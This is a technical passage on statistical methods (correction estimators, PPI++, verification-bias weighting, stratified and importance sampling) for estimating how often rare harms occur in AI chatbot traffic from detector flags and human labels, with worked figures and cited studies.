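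The variance formulas give the following sample sizes for a harm that occurs in 0.1% of traffic, a recall of 90% and a relative standard error of 10%. All labels come from a random sample of traffic, so the recall estimate needed for the correction also has to come from whatever positives the sample contains.

| Method | $f$ = 1% | $f$ = 0.1% | $f$ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 1.26 million | 135,000 | 23,400 |
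| PPI | 1.0 million | 110,000 | 20,000 |
| Direct labeling | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| PPI++ | 92,600 | 57,300 | 19,000 |

PPI++ saves about $r \times v$ (recall times positive predictive value) of the labels that direct labeling needs, which is 7% for the 1% detector, 43% for the 0.1% detector and 81% for the third. Ordinary PPI beats direct labeling only if more than about half of the flags are correct. The theorem ranks PPI above the correction but doesn't compare either with direct labeling.

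The ranking can change if a team can collect positives separately, because it can choose the best split for the correction instead of taking positives as they come. At $f$ = 0.01%, the correction then needs about 13,100 labels, compared with 19,000 for PPI++. At $f$ = 0.1%, it would still need more than twice as many as PPI++.

These results assume a large sample, and $\lambda^*$ must also be estimated. A random sample of 1,000 conversations contains no harmful ones 37% of the time. PPI++ then estimates both $\lambda$ and the prevalence as zero, with a standard error of zero. Direct labeling also estimates the prevalence as zero, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%.

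The simulations by Chen and colleagues used 2,000 items with an average of 20, 100 or 200 labels, and judges whose recall and specificity were between 60% and 80%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than PPI intervals. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, the correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. But the simulations didn't include direct labeling, and by Lee and colleagues' threshold, all these judges are too weak for correction to beat it at any prevalence.

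A test on real data has the same gap. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using 40 to 50 human votes and a language-model judge's verdicts. On average, the 90% intervals were 76 to 96 percentage points wide for the correction and 27 to 30 for PPI++. The human votes alone would have given intervals about 23 to 26 points wide by the usual formula for a proportion. PPI++ did much better than the correction, but it isn't clear that adding the judge's verdicts helped.

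### When the labels come from other traffic

Lee and colleagues recommend the correction despite its higher variance, because PPI and PPI++ assume that the labeled sample has the same prevalence as the traffic they measure. This may be false if a team labeled its sample last quarter or collected it to study the detector's mistakes. The correction assumes only that the false-positive rate and recall are the same in the sample and the traffic. In their simulation, which kept the judge's error rates fixed and the true prevalence at 50%, only the correction remained unbiased as the prevalence in the labeled data varied from 25% to 75%.

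Meertens, Diks and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the output quality of official statistics based on machine learning algorithms*, worked out the size of the error for the calibration estimator. If the prevalence has changed by $\delta$ since labeling, the bias is

$$-\delta\,\frac{(1-\theta)f(1-f) + \theta r(1-r)}{p(1-p)},$$

where $\theta$ and $p$ are the values at the time of labeling. More labels don't reduce it. Meertens and colleagues also proved a lower limit for the bias. For a classifier that is at most 99% accurate on each class, the limit is about 4% of the change, but with the 1% detector and a harm at 0.1%, the bias is 93% of the change.

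In the general formula, when prevalence rises by $\delta$, the flag rate rises by $J\delta$ and the estimate by $\lambda J\delta$, so a small $\lambda$ suppresses real changes along with noise. The table shows the average result if prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2% after labeling while $f$ and $r$ stay the same.

| Method | What the labeled sample must share with current traffic | Estimate, $f$ = 1% | Estimate, $f$ = 0.1% |
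|---|---|---|---|
| Direct labeling | Prevalence | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| PPI++ | Harmful share of flagged and of unflagged items | 0.107% | 0.143% |
| PPI | Gap between flag rate and prevalence | 0.189% | 0.190% |
| Correction | False-positive rate and recall | 0.200% | 0.200% |

Even so, after such a doubling with the 1% detector, the correction has a lower mean squared error than PPI++ only above about 14,000 old labels. PPI++ is off by 0.093 points on average, but with a few thousand labels the correction's standard error is larger than that.

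The correction's assumption can also fail. If $f$ rises from 1% to 1.09% and the harm doesn't change, the correction with an old validation set gives 0.2%, while PPI++ with the same old labels gives 0.107%. Fiedler found a severe case when using the language model Mistral Large to compare two other models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's error rates depended heavily on which model had written the answer. The first model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the correction with a single validation set for both models put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49 points behind). PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put it ahead, but by 15 points, and the interval still excluded the true difference.

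A fresh random sample of current traffic avoids both problems. Direct labeling and PPI++ are then valid even if the prevalence or the detector has changed, and PPI++ is usually the better choice because in large samples it needs no more labels than direct labeling. Sampling risky conversations more often and reweighting them can further reduce the number of labels needed. The correction makes the most sense when the labels have to come from somewhere else and there is good reason to think $f$ has stayed the same.

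### When to leave the raw rate uncorrected

The warning that a corrected estimate can be worse than the raw flag rate comes from Greiner (2003), in *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*. With a rare harm and plenty of traffic, correcting reduces the mean squared error if the variance it adds is smaller than the squared bias it removes:

$$\frac{(1-\theta)^2 f(1-f)}{J^2 m_0} < (p-\theta)^2.$$

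When false alarms far outnumber missed cases, $p-\theta$ is close to $f$, and the condition becomes roughly $m_0 f > 1/J^2$. Correction then improves on the raw rate once a team can expect the detector to flag one or two of its labeled negatives. That takes about 130 negatives for the 1% detector and 1,500 for the 0.1% detector. At $f$ = 0.02%, missed cases cancel half of the false alarms, so the raw rate is only 10% too high, and correction needs about 25,000 negatives to improve on it.

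However, an estimate can be more accurate than the raw rate and still be of little use. With the 1% detector, labeling just 11 random conversations would beat the raw rate, even though 99% of the time the reviewers would find no harm and report a prevalence of zero. With the 0.1% detector, direct labeling beats the raw rate at about 1,240 labels, fewer than the correction needs. The criterion also requires an estimate of the bias, which depends on the same poorly known $f$.

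Pinterest's rule of thumb is easier to apply. When the estimated $f$ reaches a tenth of the measured rate, about a tenth of the flags are false, and the raw rate is approximately $r\theta/0.9$. The raw rate is then almost exactly right if recall is 90%, but 22% too low if recall is 70%, so a team using this rule should also monitor recall.

Dobi and colleagues also switch the correction on when the measured gap between the language model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric can reliably detect. In three typical configurations, that is a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% of the average rate. This second trigger is meant to keep labeling errors from being mistaken for a real trend, because trends matter more on a dashboard than the exact level does.

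Leaving the rate uncorrected doesn't save many labels, because the team still has to show that $f$ is below Pinterest's threshold. For a harm at 0.1%, that takes 30,000 labeled negatives with no false positives, by the rule of three. If the team labeled 30,000 random conversations from current traffic, the direct estimate would have a relative standard error of 18%, and PPI++ with $f$ = 0.01% would reduce it to 8%.

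## How much is saved by labeling only what the detector flags?

Most of the labels in a large validation set go to conversations that the detector didn't flag. To measure the 1% detector's false-positive rate with 1.25 million labeled negatives, reviewers would read about 12,500 false alarms and 1,237,500 unflagged harmless conversations. A team can find the same false alarms by running the detector first and reading only what it flags.

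The detector flags a share $p$ of all items, and a share $1-v$ of those flags are false, so false alarms make up $p(1-v)$ of the traffic. Harmless items make up $1-\theta$. Dividing the first by the second gives the false-positive rate:

$$f = \frac{p(1-v)}{1-\theta}.$$

The team can estimate $p$ by scoring traffic, which takes little effort, and reviewers need to label only flagged items to estimate $v$. The formula also uses the prevalence, which these labels don't fully measure, but for a rare harm the team can treat every unflagged item as harmless with little error. The denominator then becomes $1-pv$. In the running example that is 99.91% instead of 99.90%, and $f$ comes out as 0.9999% instead of 1%. The error is larger for common conditions. At a prevalence of 20% and a recall of 75%, $f$ would come out about 6% too low.

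In *Disease misclassification in electronic healthcare database studies*, Bollaerts, Rekkas and colleagues (2020) published this identity in terms of specificity, along with formulas for every other pair of accuracy measures. They wanted to spare researchers the very large validation studies needed to measure specificity when a disease is rare. They cite a review in which only about half of validation studies reported specificity, while 64% reported the positive predictive value.

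### Where the saving comes from

Scoring 1.25 million random conversations with the 1% detector produces about 13,600 flags. If reviewers read all of them, they can estimate $f$ as precisely as they would from 1.25 million labeled negatives, with 92 times fewer labels. Skipping the unflagged conversations loses almost no precision, because an unflagged conversation can't be a false alarm.

With more traffic, the team can read a random sample of the flags instead. If it scores $n$ items and reviews $k$ flags, the variance is

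$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat f) \approx (1-v)^2\,\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + p^2\,\frac{v(1-v)}{k}.$$

The first term comes from random variation in the number of flags, and only scoring more traffic reduces it. The table gives the combinations that match the precision of 1.25 million labeled negatives.

| Conversations scored | Flags raised | Flags to review |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 million | 13,600 | 13,600 |
| 2.5 million | 27,200 | 2,100 |
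| 12.5 million | 136,000 | 1,250 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1,140 |

So few labels are enough because the flag rate scales down any error in $v$. A sample of 1,140 flags gives $v$ a standard error of 0.82 percentage points. Multiplying that by the flag rate of 1.089% gives $f$ a standard error of 0.009 percentage points, which is the tolerance worked out at the start.

*Estimation of sensitivity and specificity arising from validity studies with incomplete designs* (Reichenheim and Ponce de Leon, 2002) gives an invented example in which a test flags 570 of 5,000 people. Checking everyone gives a specificity of 90% with a standard error of 0.43 points. Checking all 570 flagged people and only 1,140 of the others gives the same specificity and standard error with about a third as many checks. However, the standard error of sensitivity rises from 4.0 to 7.4 points, because the missed cases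 are all among the unflagged people.

### Prevalence without a false-positive rate

If the reviewed flags come from the traffic that the team wants to measure, it doesn't need $f$ at all. The flag rate is $p = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$, and by the identity above, the last term equals $p(1-v)$. Substituting and solving gives

$$\theta = \frac{pv}{r}.$$

The product $pv$ is the share of traffic that is both flagged and harmful. Dividing it by recall gives the share of all traffic that is harmful, including the cases the detector missed. For the 1% detector, this is 1.089% × 8.26% / 90% = 0.1%.

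If recall is known and traffic is plentiful, a relative standard error of $\varepsilon$ takes

$$k \approx \frac{1-v}{v\,\varepsilon^2} \approx \frac{f}{r\theta\,\varepsilon^2}$$

reviewed flags. For 10%, that is about 1,110 flags with the 1% detector and 111 with the 0.1% detector. With the running example's one million conversations, the numbers rise only to 1,120 and 117.

The number of labels now grows with $1/\theta$ instead of $1/\theta^2$. The next table compares the methods for the 1% detector at a relative standard error of 10%, again with recall known and plenty of traffic.

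| Prevalence | Labeled negatives | Direct labeling | Reviewed flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12,500 | 9,900 | 110 |
| 0.1% | 1.25 million | 100,000 | 1,110 |
| 0.01% | 125 million | 1 million | 11,100 |

This method also needs less traffic than measuring $f$. At a prevalence of 0.1%, 111,000 scored conversations are enough if reviewers read all 1,210 or so flags. Measuring $f$ well enough for the correction takes at least 1.25 million. If a batch of traffic contains 50 extra false alarms by chance, reviewers find and remove them, so they cause no error. A false-positive rate measured on other traffic can't account for them.

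The saving is even larger for very rare events. In the earlier OpenAI self-harm example, reaching 10% took 1.4 million labeled negatives or 3.3 million direct labels. Scoring 3.7 million turns and reading the roughly 137 the grader flags would also reach 10%, provided recall really is 90%.

Bollaerts and colleagues also compared sets of inputs by shifting each input up or down by one standard error. In the scenarios they tried, the flag rate, recall and positive predictive value together gave the smallest errors. One of their examples is intussusception, a bowel obstruction in children. Among 417,997 patients, a search of diagnosis and billing codes flagged 185, of whom 72.4% had the condition, and the search caught 89.3% of all cases. The formula gives a prevalence of 0.036%, which matches the 150 cases in the original study. By the first identity, the search wrongly flagged about one healthy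 patient in 8,200. Bollaerts and colleagues report an interval of 0.034%–0.038% for the prevalence, which is too narrow, because uncertainty in the positive predictive value alone would widen it to 0.032%–0.039%.

The value of $v$ has to be estimated from current flags, because it changes with the prevalence. *SCARCE* (2026) uses $pv/r$ to estimate how often AI systems fail, but computes $v$ and $r$ once from labeled examples and treats both as constants. This works if harmless items almost never come near the detector's threshold, so that $v$ stays close to 1, but it doesn't work for the 1% detector. If the prevalence doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, the flag rate rises to 1.178% and the true $v$ rises from 8.3% to 15.3%. A team that kept the old $v$ would estimate the prevalence at 0.108% instead of 0.2%.

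### Recall has to come from somewhere else

Reviewers who read only flagged items learn nothing about the harm the detector missed, no matter how many they read. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes this problem for a language model that labels job postings as remote. The model is almost always right when it labels a posting "remote", so a researcher who checked only those postings would be satisfied and never notice how many remote jobs the model missed.

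Without a recall estimate, a team can still report $pv$ as a lower limit on the prevalence. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) reports such a limit for people who appear in both the training and the test data of face-recognition systems. The limit is the flag rate multiplied by the share of matches that reviewers confirmed in a sample of flagged matches. It leaves out any overlap that the automatic search missed.

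One way to estimate recall is to run the detector on known positives. With 100 of them and a recall of 90%, the relative standard error of $\hat r$ is 3.3%. To keep the total relative standard error at 10%, the team would have to review 1,260 flags from the million conversations instead of 1,120. Unrepresentative positives are a bigger risk. If the detector catches 90% of them but only 60% of the harm in real traffic, the prevalence estimate will be a third too low, and reviewing more flags won't reveal the error.

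The alternative is to read a random sample of unflagged conversations. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* took a similar step in 2026, when its evaluation added an expert check of claims that an automatic verifier had accepted, because the main audit covered only flagged ones. The share of unflagged items that are harmful is

$$u = \frac{\theta(1-r)}{1-p},$$

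an identity that *Auditing the Judge* (2026) proves for errors in AI answers released without review. In the running example, $u$ is about one in 9,900. The prevalence is then $pv + (1-p)u$, as in the calibration estimator, with no separate estimate of recall.

Suppose reviewers have read all 10,890 flagged conversations out of the million and found 900 harmful ones. They then read 10,000 of the unflagged conversations, so each one they read represents about 99 unflagged conversations.

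| Missed cases found | Chance | Estimated recall | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 100% | 0.090% |
| 1 | 37% | 90% | 0.100% |
| 2 | 19% | 82% | 0.110% |
| 3 | 6% | 75% | 0.120% |

The recall estimate is crude, but the prevalence estimate is usable because most of the harm is in the flagged group. If reviewers find no missed cases, the rule of three still gives upper limits of 0.03% for $u$ and about 0.12% for the prevalence.

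Here too, labelers don't have to read every flagged conversation. By the variance formulas, labeling 4,000 flagged and 13,000 unflagged conversations would give a relative standard error of 10%, for a total of 17,000 labels, compared with 92,600 for PPI++ with a simple random sample. Dividing the unflagged conversations further by the detector's score can reduce the total. The number of labels needed depends heavily on recall, though. If the detector caught only half of the harm, the unflagged sample alone would have to exceed 50,000.

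### Partial verification bias

If a team labels many flagged items and a few unflagged ones, then computes error rates from one confusion matrix containing all of them, the rates will be biased. Epidemiologists call this partial verification bias, and Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983.

Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. Of 500 patients, 100 have an abnormal scan. Of those 100, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 patients with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Calculated from only the biopsied patients, sensitivity is 50/55, or 91%, and specificity is 35/60, or 58%.

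The Begg and Greenes correction applies the cancer rate found by biopsy to everyone with the same scan result. Two thirds of the 100 people with abnormal scans would have cancer, or 67 people, as would one eighth of the 400 with normal scans, or 50 people. Sensitivity is therefore 67/117, or 57%, and specificity is 350/383, or 91%, whereas without the correction sensitivity had seemed high and specificity low.

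When harm is rare, the distortion can produce an impossible prevalence estimate. If reviewers read all 10,890 flagged conversations and an equal number of unflagged ones, the combined labels give the 1% detector a false-positive rate of 48%. With that rate, the confusion-matrix correction gives a prevalence of about −90%.

The remedy is to weight each reviewed conversation by the inverse of its chance of being selected, a method called Horvitz–Thompson weighting. Flagged conversations get a weight of 1 because reviewers read them all. Each reviewed unflagged conversation gets a weight of 989,110/10,890, or about 91. The estimated false-positive rate then returns to 1%.

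Weighting is also needed when a test set has a higher share of positives than the full data. *AMLworld-Compact* (2026) shrinks a money-laundering test set by keeping every illicit transaction and only two legitimate ones for each. A rule that flags everything has a positive predictive value of 33.3% on the small set and 0.123% on the full one. Weighting the small set's results recovers the 0.123% figure.

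Weighting works if reviewers read a random sample of each group. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that the positive predictive value is then correct even without weights. But doctors often order the definitive test based on a patient's history or symptoms as well as the first test's result. Reviewers who choose unflagged conversations because a user complained would create the same problem, and would probably overestimate how many harmful conversations the detector missed. A team can't detect a selection effect from the labels alone if it depends on something nobody recorded, but can avoid the problem by drawing its own random sample.

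Cronin and Vickers mainly warn about small counts. In their example, the corrected sensitivity is 57% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans find five cancers, 77% if they find two, and 100% if they find none. They also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no missed cases. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. As with zero false positives, bootstrapping doesn't help. Cronin and Vickers suggest planning to test a random sample of people with negative results that is large enough to include an adequate number of missed cases.

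### Reviewing all flags and a sample of the rest

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, developed this design for algorithms that search electronic health records. Reviewers read the chart of every flagged patient and of a random sample of unflagged patients. If they find $a$ true and $b$ false positives among the flags, and $c$ missed cases in a sample of $m$ from $N_-$ unflagged patients, the estimates are

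$$\widehat{\mathrm{FN}} = \frac{N_-}{m}\,c, \qquad \hat r = \frac{a}{a+\widehat{\mathrm{FN}}}, \qquad \hat f = \frac{b}{b+N_--\widehat{\mathrm{FN}}}.$$

To choose the sample size $m$, the team sets a target width for each interval. It then uses the algorithm's own risk scores to guess how many cases the algorithm has missed, and picks the smallest $m$ that should meet every target. If reviewers find no missed cases in a simple random sample, the team replaces the usual interval with an exact version of the rule of three.

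An optional second phase directs reviewers to the patients whom the algorithm is most likely to have missed:

1. Reviewers read a pilot sample of unflagged charts. The team has already sorted all unflagged patients into groups by risk score.
2. The team estimates the share of missed cases in each group, adding half a case so that no estimate is zero.
3. It projects the variance of the total number of missed cases under two plans. One continues with random sampling, and the other puts more of the remaining reviews where they should reduce the variance most.
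4. It switches to the second plan if the variance under random sampling is more than 1.10 times as large. Otherwise it continues at random.

The final estimate combines both phases using weights the team can calculate before seeing any labels, so the switch doesn't bias the estimated number of missed cases.

Tang and colleagues simulated cohorts of 3,000 patients with prevalences of 5%, 10% and 20%. They also varied the algorithm's accuracy, the pilot size, the number of unflagged charts reviewed (150, 275 or 400) and how strongly risk scores predicted missed cases, and ran each of the 162 resulting scenarios 2,000 times. Treating the reviewed charts as a random sample overstated sensitivity by an average of 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. Weighting the charts to account for how they were selected reduced the bias to about half a point for sensitivity and practically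 zero for specificity, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.1% to 96.1% of runs. The intervals were on average 23 points wide for sensitivity and 0.3 points wide for specificity.

The switching rule reduced the error by only about 4% when the scores strongly predicted missed cases, and made almost no difference when they didn't. Tang and colleagues also tested a scenario in which second-phase reviewers were slightly more likely to read charts of patients with the disease (an odds ratio of 1.2). Sensitivity estimates then became too low and their coverage fell, with or without the rule.

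They next applied the design to 3,336 breast cancer patients in Duke University's health system, using an algorithm that detects whether the cancer has returned. Reviewers had read every chart, so the true answers were known. They drew 500 repeated samples for each of three follow-up periods, with a pilot of 75 charts. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors.

| | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
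|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with enough follow-up | 2,503 | 2,051 | 1,649 |
| Cancer returned | 4.3% | 6.6% | 9.5% |
| Unflagged charts reviewed | 125 | 150 | 175 |
| True sensitivity | 63.0% | 64.7% | 67.9% |
| Error in sensitivity, random sampling (points) | 13.6 | 11.1 | 8.0 |
| Error in sensitivity, switching rule (points) | 13.7 | 10.8 | 8.2 |
| How often the rule switched | 12% | 23% | 46% |

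The rule helped slightly in one period and hurt slightly in the other two. Even an allocation based on the true answers would have cut the variance only modestly, since random sampling's variance was 1.08 to 1.24 times as large. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend random sampling as the default.

At three years, the error in specificity was only 0.03 percentage points, but this figure applies only to those 2,503 patients. Reviewers had read every flagged chart, so they knew exactly how many false alarms the cohort contained. A team that wants to use $f$ on later traffic must also allow for chance variation in that number. With about 2,400 patients whose cancer hadn't returned, this variation adds a standard error of 0.34 points, eleven times as large as the first error.

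The budgets for unflagged charts are also far too small for rare harm. In the running example, a sample of 175 unflagged conversations would contain no missed cases 98% of the time. The recall estimate would then be 100%, and a pilot would supply no missed cases for the switching rule to use. By the rule of three, up to 1.7% of unflagged conversations could still be harmful, which is 17 times the prevalence.

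### Too few positives even with extra flagged items

Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) used the same design for language-model detectors in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They built scanners that read records of AI agents taking tests and look for four flaws in the tests. For example, an agent may be able to see the answer, or the instructions may leave the answer format unclear. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each ran all four scanners.

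Mohl and colleagues wanted about 100 verified positives, enough to estimate a recall of 85% to within about 8.5 percentage points. They calculated that at a prevalence of 10%, a random sample would need about 1,000 transcripts to get that many. To save labels, they instead aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and they weighted the results by the inverse of each transcript's chance of selection.

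Reviewers made 742 judgments across the four flaws, but no flaw reached 100 positives. They confirmed 62 cases of access to answers, 20 of unclear answer formats, 19 of guessable answers and 10 of broken tools. With so few positives, the recall estimates are imprecise. For GPT-5.4's broken-tools scanner, estimated recall was 74%, with a 95% interval from 42% to 100%.

For unclear answer formats, GPT-5.4 flagged 14 of the 20 confirmed cases, a raw recall of 70%. Weighting lowered recall to 25%, with an interval from 13% to 51%, because the six missed transcripts represented about three times as many flawed transcripts as the 14 caught ones. Weighting also raised specificity from 83% to 97%. The positive predictive value was 37% with or without weights, as de Groot and colleagues would predict when selection depends on the flag.

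Reviewing more flags would have brought Mohl and colleagues closer to 100 positives but would not have made their recall estimate much more certain. In the running example, reading 1,210 of the 1% detector's flags would find about 100 harmful conversations, but the detector caught all of them, so they don't show how many it missed.

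## How should labels be spread across risk scores?

A team that labels both flagged and unflagged conversations has to decide how many of each to read. If the detector also gives every conversation a risk score, the team can divide the conversations into more than two groups by score, or let each conversation's chance of selection depend on its score.

### Stratified estimates and Neyman allocation

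Suppose the team divides its traffic into strata before labeling anything. Stratum $h$ contains a share $W_h$ of all conversations, which the team knows because the detector has scored them, and a share $\theta_h$ of the stratum is harmful. Reviewers label $k_h$ random conversations from it and find a harmful share $\hat\theta_h$. The stratified estimate weights each result by the size of its stratum:

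$$\hat\theta = \sum_h W_h\hat\theta_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{k_h}, \qquad S_h = \sqrt{\theta_h(1-\theta_h)}.$$

$S_h$ is the standard deviation of the yes/no labels in the stratum. It is zero when every conversation has the same label and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half are harmful.

For a fixed total of $k$ labels, the best split is again the one at which moving a label from one group to another changes nothing. This requires $W_hS_h/k_h$ to be the same everywhere, so

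$$k_h = k\,\frac{W_hS_h}{\sum_j W_jS_j}.$$

Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. Substituting it into the variance and solving for the number of labels gives

$$k = \frac{\left(\sum_h W_hS_h\right)^2}{\varepsilon^2\theta^2}.$$

If the two strata are the conversations the 1% detector flags and those it doesn't, this gives 16,800 labels for a relative standard error of 10%, which matches the earlier total of about 17,000. Random sampling would need 100,000 for the same error.

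| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic, $W_h$ | 1.089% | 98.911% |
| Harmful share, $\theta_h$ | 8.26% | 0.0101% |
| Standard deviation, $S_h$ | 0.275 | 0.0101 |
| $W_hS_h$ | 0.0030 | 0.0099 |
| Labels | 3,900 | 12,900 |

Nearly all of this saving comes from reading a much larger fraction of the flagged conversations. If the team labeled each of the two strata in proportion to its size, it would need 92,600 labels, the same as PPI++ with a random sample. Splitting the labels evenly between the strata would take 21,600. With two strata, an even split never needs more than twice as many labels as the best split, but proportional allocation has no such limit. Mohl and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts, so their split was reasonable and their main problem was having too few labels.

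For the 0.1% detector the total is about 12,000 labels, only 29% lower, although this detector raises a tenth as many false alarms. About 11,000 of those labels go to unflagged conversations. Even a detector with no false alarms would need

$$k \approx \frac{1-r}{\varepsilon^2\theta} = 10{,}000,$$

because reviewers would still have to measure the tenth of the harm that it misses. Recall barely affected the precision of the confusion-matrix correction, but here it largely sets the cost.

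### Splitting the unflagged conversations

The risk score can reduce the number of labels needed if missed cases tend to score just below the threshold. If the team puts the highest-scoring unflagged conversations, equal to 1% of all traffic, into a separate near-miss stratum, the size of the reduction depends on how much of the missed harm that stratum contains.

| Share of missed harm in the near-miss stratum | Labels, $f$ = 1% | Labels, $f$ = 0.1% |
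|---|---|---|
| 1% (the score is uninformative) | 16,800 | 12,000 |
| 50% | 11,500 | 7,500 |
| 80% | 6,900 | 3,900 |
| 95% | 3,800 | 1,700 |

Reviewers can't confirm from these labels that the score is this good. In the 80% row for the 1% detector, they read about 3,700 of the remaining low-scoring conversations, and there is a 93% chance that they find no harm in any of them. If they find none, the harmful share of that stratum could still be as high as 0.08% by the rule of three, which would nearly double the prevalence. If they find one harmful conversation, the prevalence estimate rises by 27% of the true prevalence. Showing that the low-scoring stratum adds less than a fifth to the prevalence would take about 14,700 labels, all harmless, which would use up most of the labels saved.

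So a team that relies on the smaller totals is trusting its risk score. It could test the score on known positives. If the detector misses 10 out of 100 and nine of those 10 score in the near-miss range, that is some evidence for the score, as long as the known positives resemble the harm in real traffic.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) stratified comments by risk score to estimate how many toxic ones a filter had missed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of automated moderation, and the paper argues that they should report recall and positive predictive value instead. Its test case was a keyword filter on 1.7 million news comments, of which 5.9% were toxic. The filter was right about nearly 95% of the comments but caught only a third of the toxic ones. A separate language model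 scored the comments that the filter had let through, 4.1% of which were toxic. The best stratified designs needed about half as many labels as random sampling to estimate that share to within 20%, while the worst did not reduce the number of labels needed.

Wei and colleagues recommend strata with equal numbers of items. This suits a harm that occurs in 4% of conversations, but at 0.1% the highest-scoring tenth would combine the flagged conversations with eight times as many unflagged ones. With the score from the 80% row, ten equal strata would need about 19,400 labels, more than splitting by flag would need.

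When a harm is rare, the strata at the top of the risk scale need to be narrow. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) sets strata with a standard method that counts the items in many narrow score bands, takes the square root of each count, and divides the running total of these roots into equal steps. Taking square roots gives sparse bands a larger share of the total, so the few items with high scores are divided more finely.

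### The best design for f is a poor design for prevalence

A team measuring the detector's false-positive rate, $f$, should spread its labels differently. Unflagged conversations barely affect the estimate of $f$, so the team should compare $W_hS_h(1-f)$ for the flagged stratum with $W_hS_hf$ for the unflagged one.

For the 1% detector, 97% of the labels should then go to flagged conversations, compared with 23% when estimating prevalence. About 1,150 labels on flagged conversations and 40 on unflagged ones give $f$ the required standard error of 0.009 percentage points. But a stratified prevalence estimate from the same labels would have a standard error of 0.16 points, because 40 labels on unflagged conversations are far too few to measure missed harm.

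A team that wants to estimate both prevalence and $f$ should use the design for prevalence, because its 3,900 flagged labels also give $f$ a standard error of about 0.005 points.

In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), the gain from a sampling design also depended on which quantity was being estimated. The paper tested a model that finds paragraphs about wages in notes of meetings with firms. Reading 60 paragraphs from each of ten score groups, rather than a random sample, cut the reported spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014, but cut the spread for positive predictive value only from 0.045 to 0.036.

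### Drawing conversations with unequal probabilities

Instead of forming strata, a team can use importance sampling, which gives each conversation its own probability of being drawn and weights its label by the inverse of that probability. The estimate is unbiased however bad the scores are, as long as every conversation has some chance of being drawn, but its variance depends heavily on the probabilities.

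Marchant and Rubinstein show that the variance is smallest when an item's chance of being drawn is proportional to the square root of the expected squared effect of its label on the estimate. For a simple share such as the prevalence, the chance should be proportional to the square root of the item's probability of being harmful, $\eta$. A flagged conversation from the 1% detector is about 820 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so the team should draw it about 29 times as often.

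Using $\eta$ itself to spread the labels finds more harm, so it may seem the natural choice. The table shows the results for the 1% detector when $\eta$ takes only two values, one for flagged conversations and one for unflagged conversations.

| Draw probability proportional to | Flagged share of labels | Harmful per 1,000 labels | Labels for a 10% relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 1.1% | 1 | 100,000 |
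| $\sqrt{\eta}$ | 24% | 20 | 17,000 |
| $\eta$ | 90% | 74 | 100,000 |
| $\eta^2$ | 99.99% | 83 | 73 million |

Sampling in proportion to $\eta$ yields 74 times as many harmful conversations as random sampling, but the estimate is no more precise because the few unflagged conversations in the sample must represent nearly all the traffic. With 17,000 labels, there is an 84% chance that the sample contains no harmful conversations that the detector missed, which leaves the estimate about 10% too low. A single missed case would add 58% of the true prevalence to the estimate. With the square-root rule, the sample contains 1.3 missed cases on average, and each adds about 8%.

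A sample can therefore look good because it contains many confirmed harms, even though its estimate depends on one or two heavily weighted positives that the sample probably missed. The usual standard error won't reveal this problem, because it also depends on the positives that were sampled.

A team can limit the damage by drawing a fraction $\delta$ of the sample at random, which prevents any weight from exceeding $1/\delta$. Marchant and Rubinstein suggest doing this so that the team can reuse the labels for other quantities. If a tenth of the draws are random, the number of labels required in the last row of the table falls from 73 million to about 101,000.

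Their own method updates the draw probabilities as labels arrive. They tested how well it estimates the F1 score, which combines recall and positive predictive value, on seven datasets. In one of these, for matching product listings, only about one pair in 1,000 was a true match. On that dataset, random sampling and proportional stratified sampling had at least ten times the mean squared error of the score-weighted methods.

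The square-root rule and Neyman allocation need almost the same number of labels to estimate prevalence (17,000 and 16,800), but they differ greatly for $f$. The best independent draws need about 52,000 labels to match the precision that stratified sampling reaches with 1,190. With independent draws, the number of flagged conversations in the sample varies by chance, which adds error even though the team already knows the flag rate.

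A team can also combine the two methods by drawing with unequal probabilities inside each stratum. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested this for estimating a classifier's error rate in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026). They measured efficiency as the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of the method tested. On breast cancer data with 50 labels, badly matched draw probabilities had an efficiency of 0.92, slightly worse than random sampling, and adding strata raised it to 1.65. On images of digits with 80 labels, adding strata lowered efficiency from 3.44 to 2.20.

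Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give each stratum labels in proportion to its size, on the grounds that nobody knows the stratum variances in advance. If the strata were flagged and unflagged conversations, this would take many labels when harm is rare. The 1% detector would need about 83,000 labels because of uncertainty about the flagged conversations alone, unless the scores also separated real harm from false alarms within the flagged group.

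### Pinterest's sampling system

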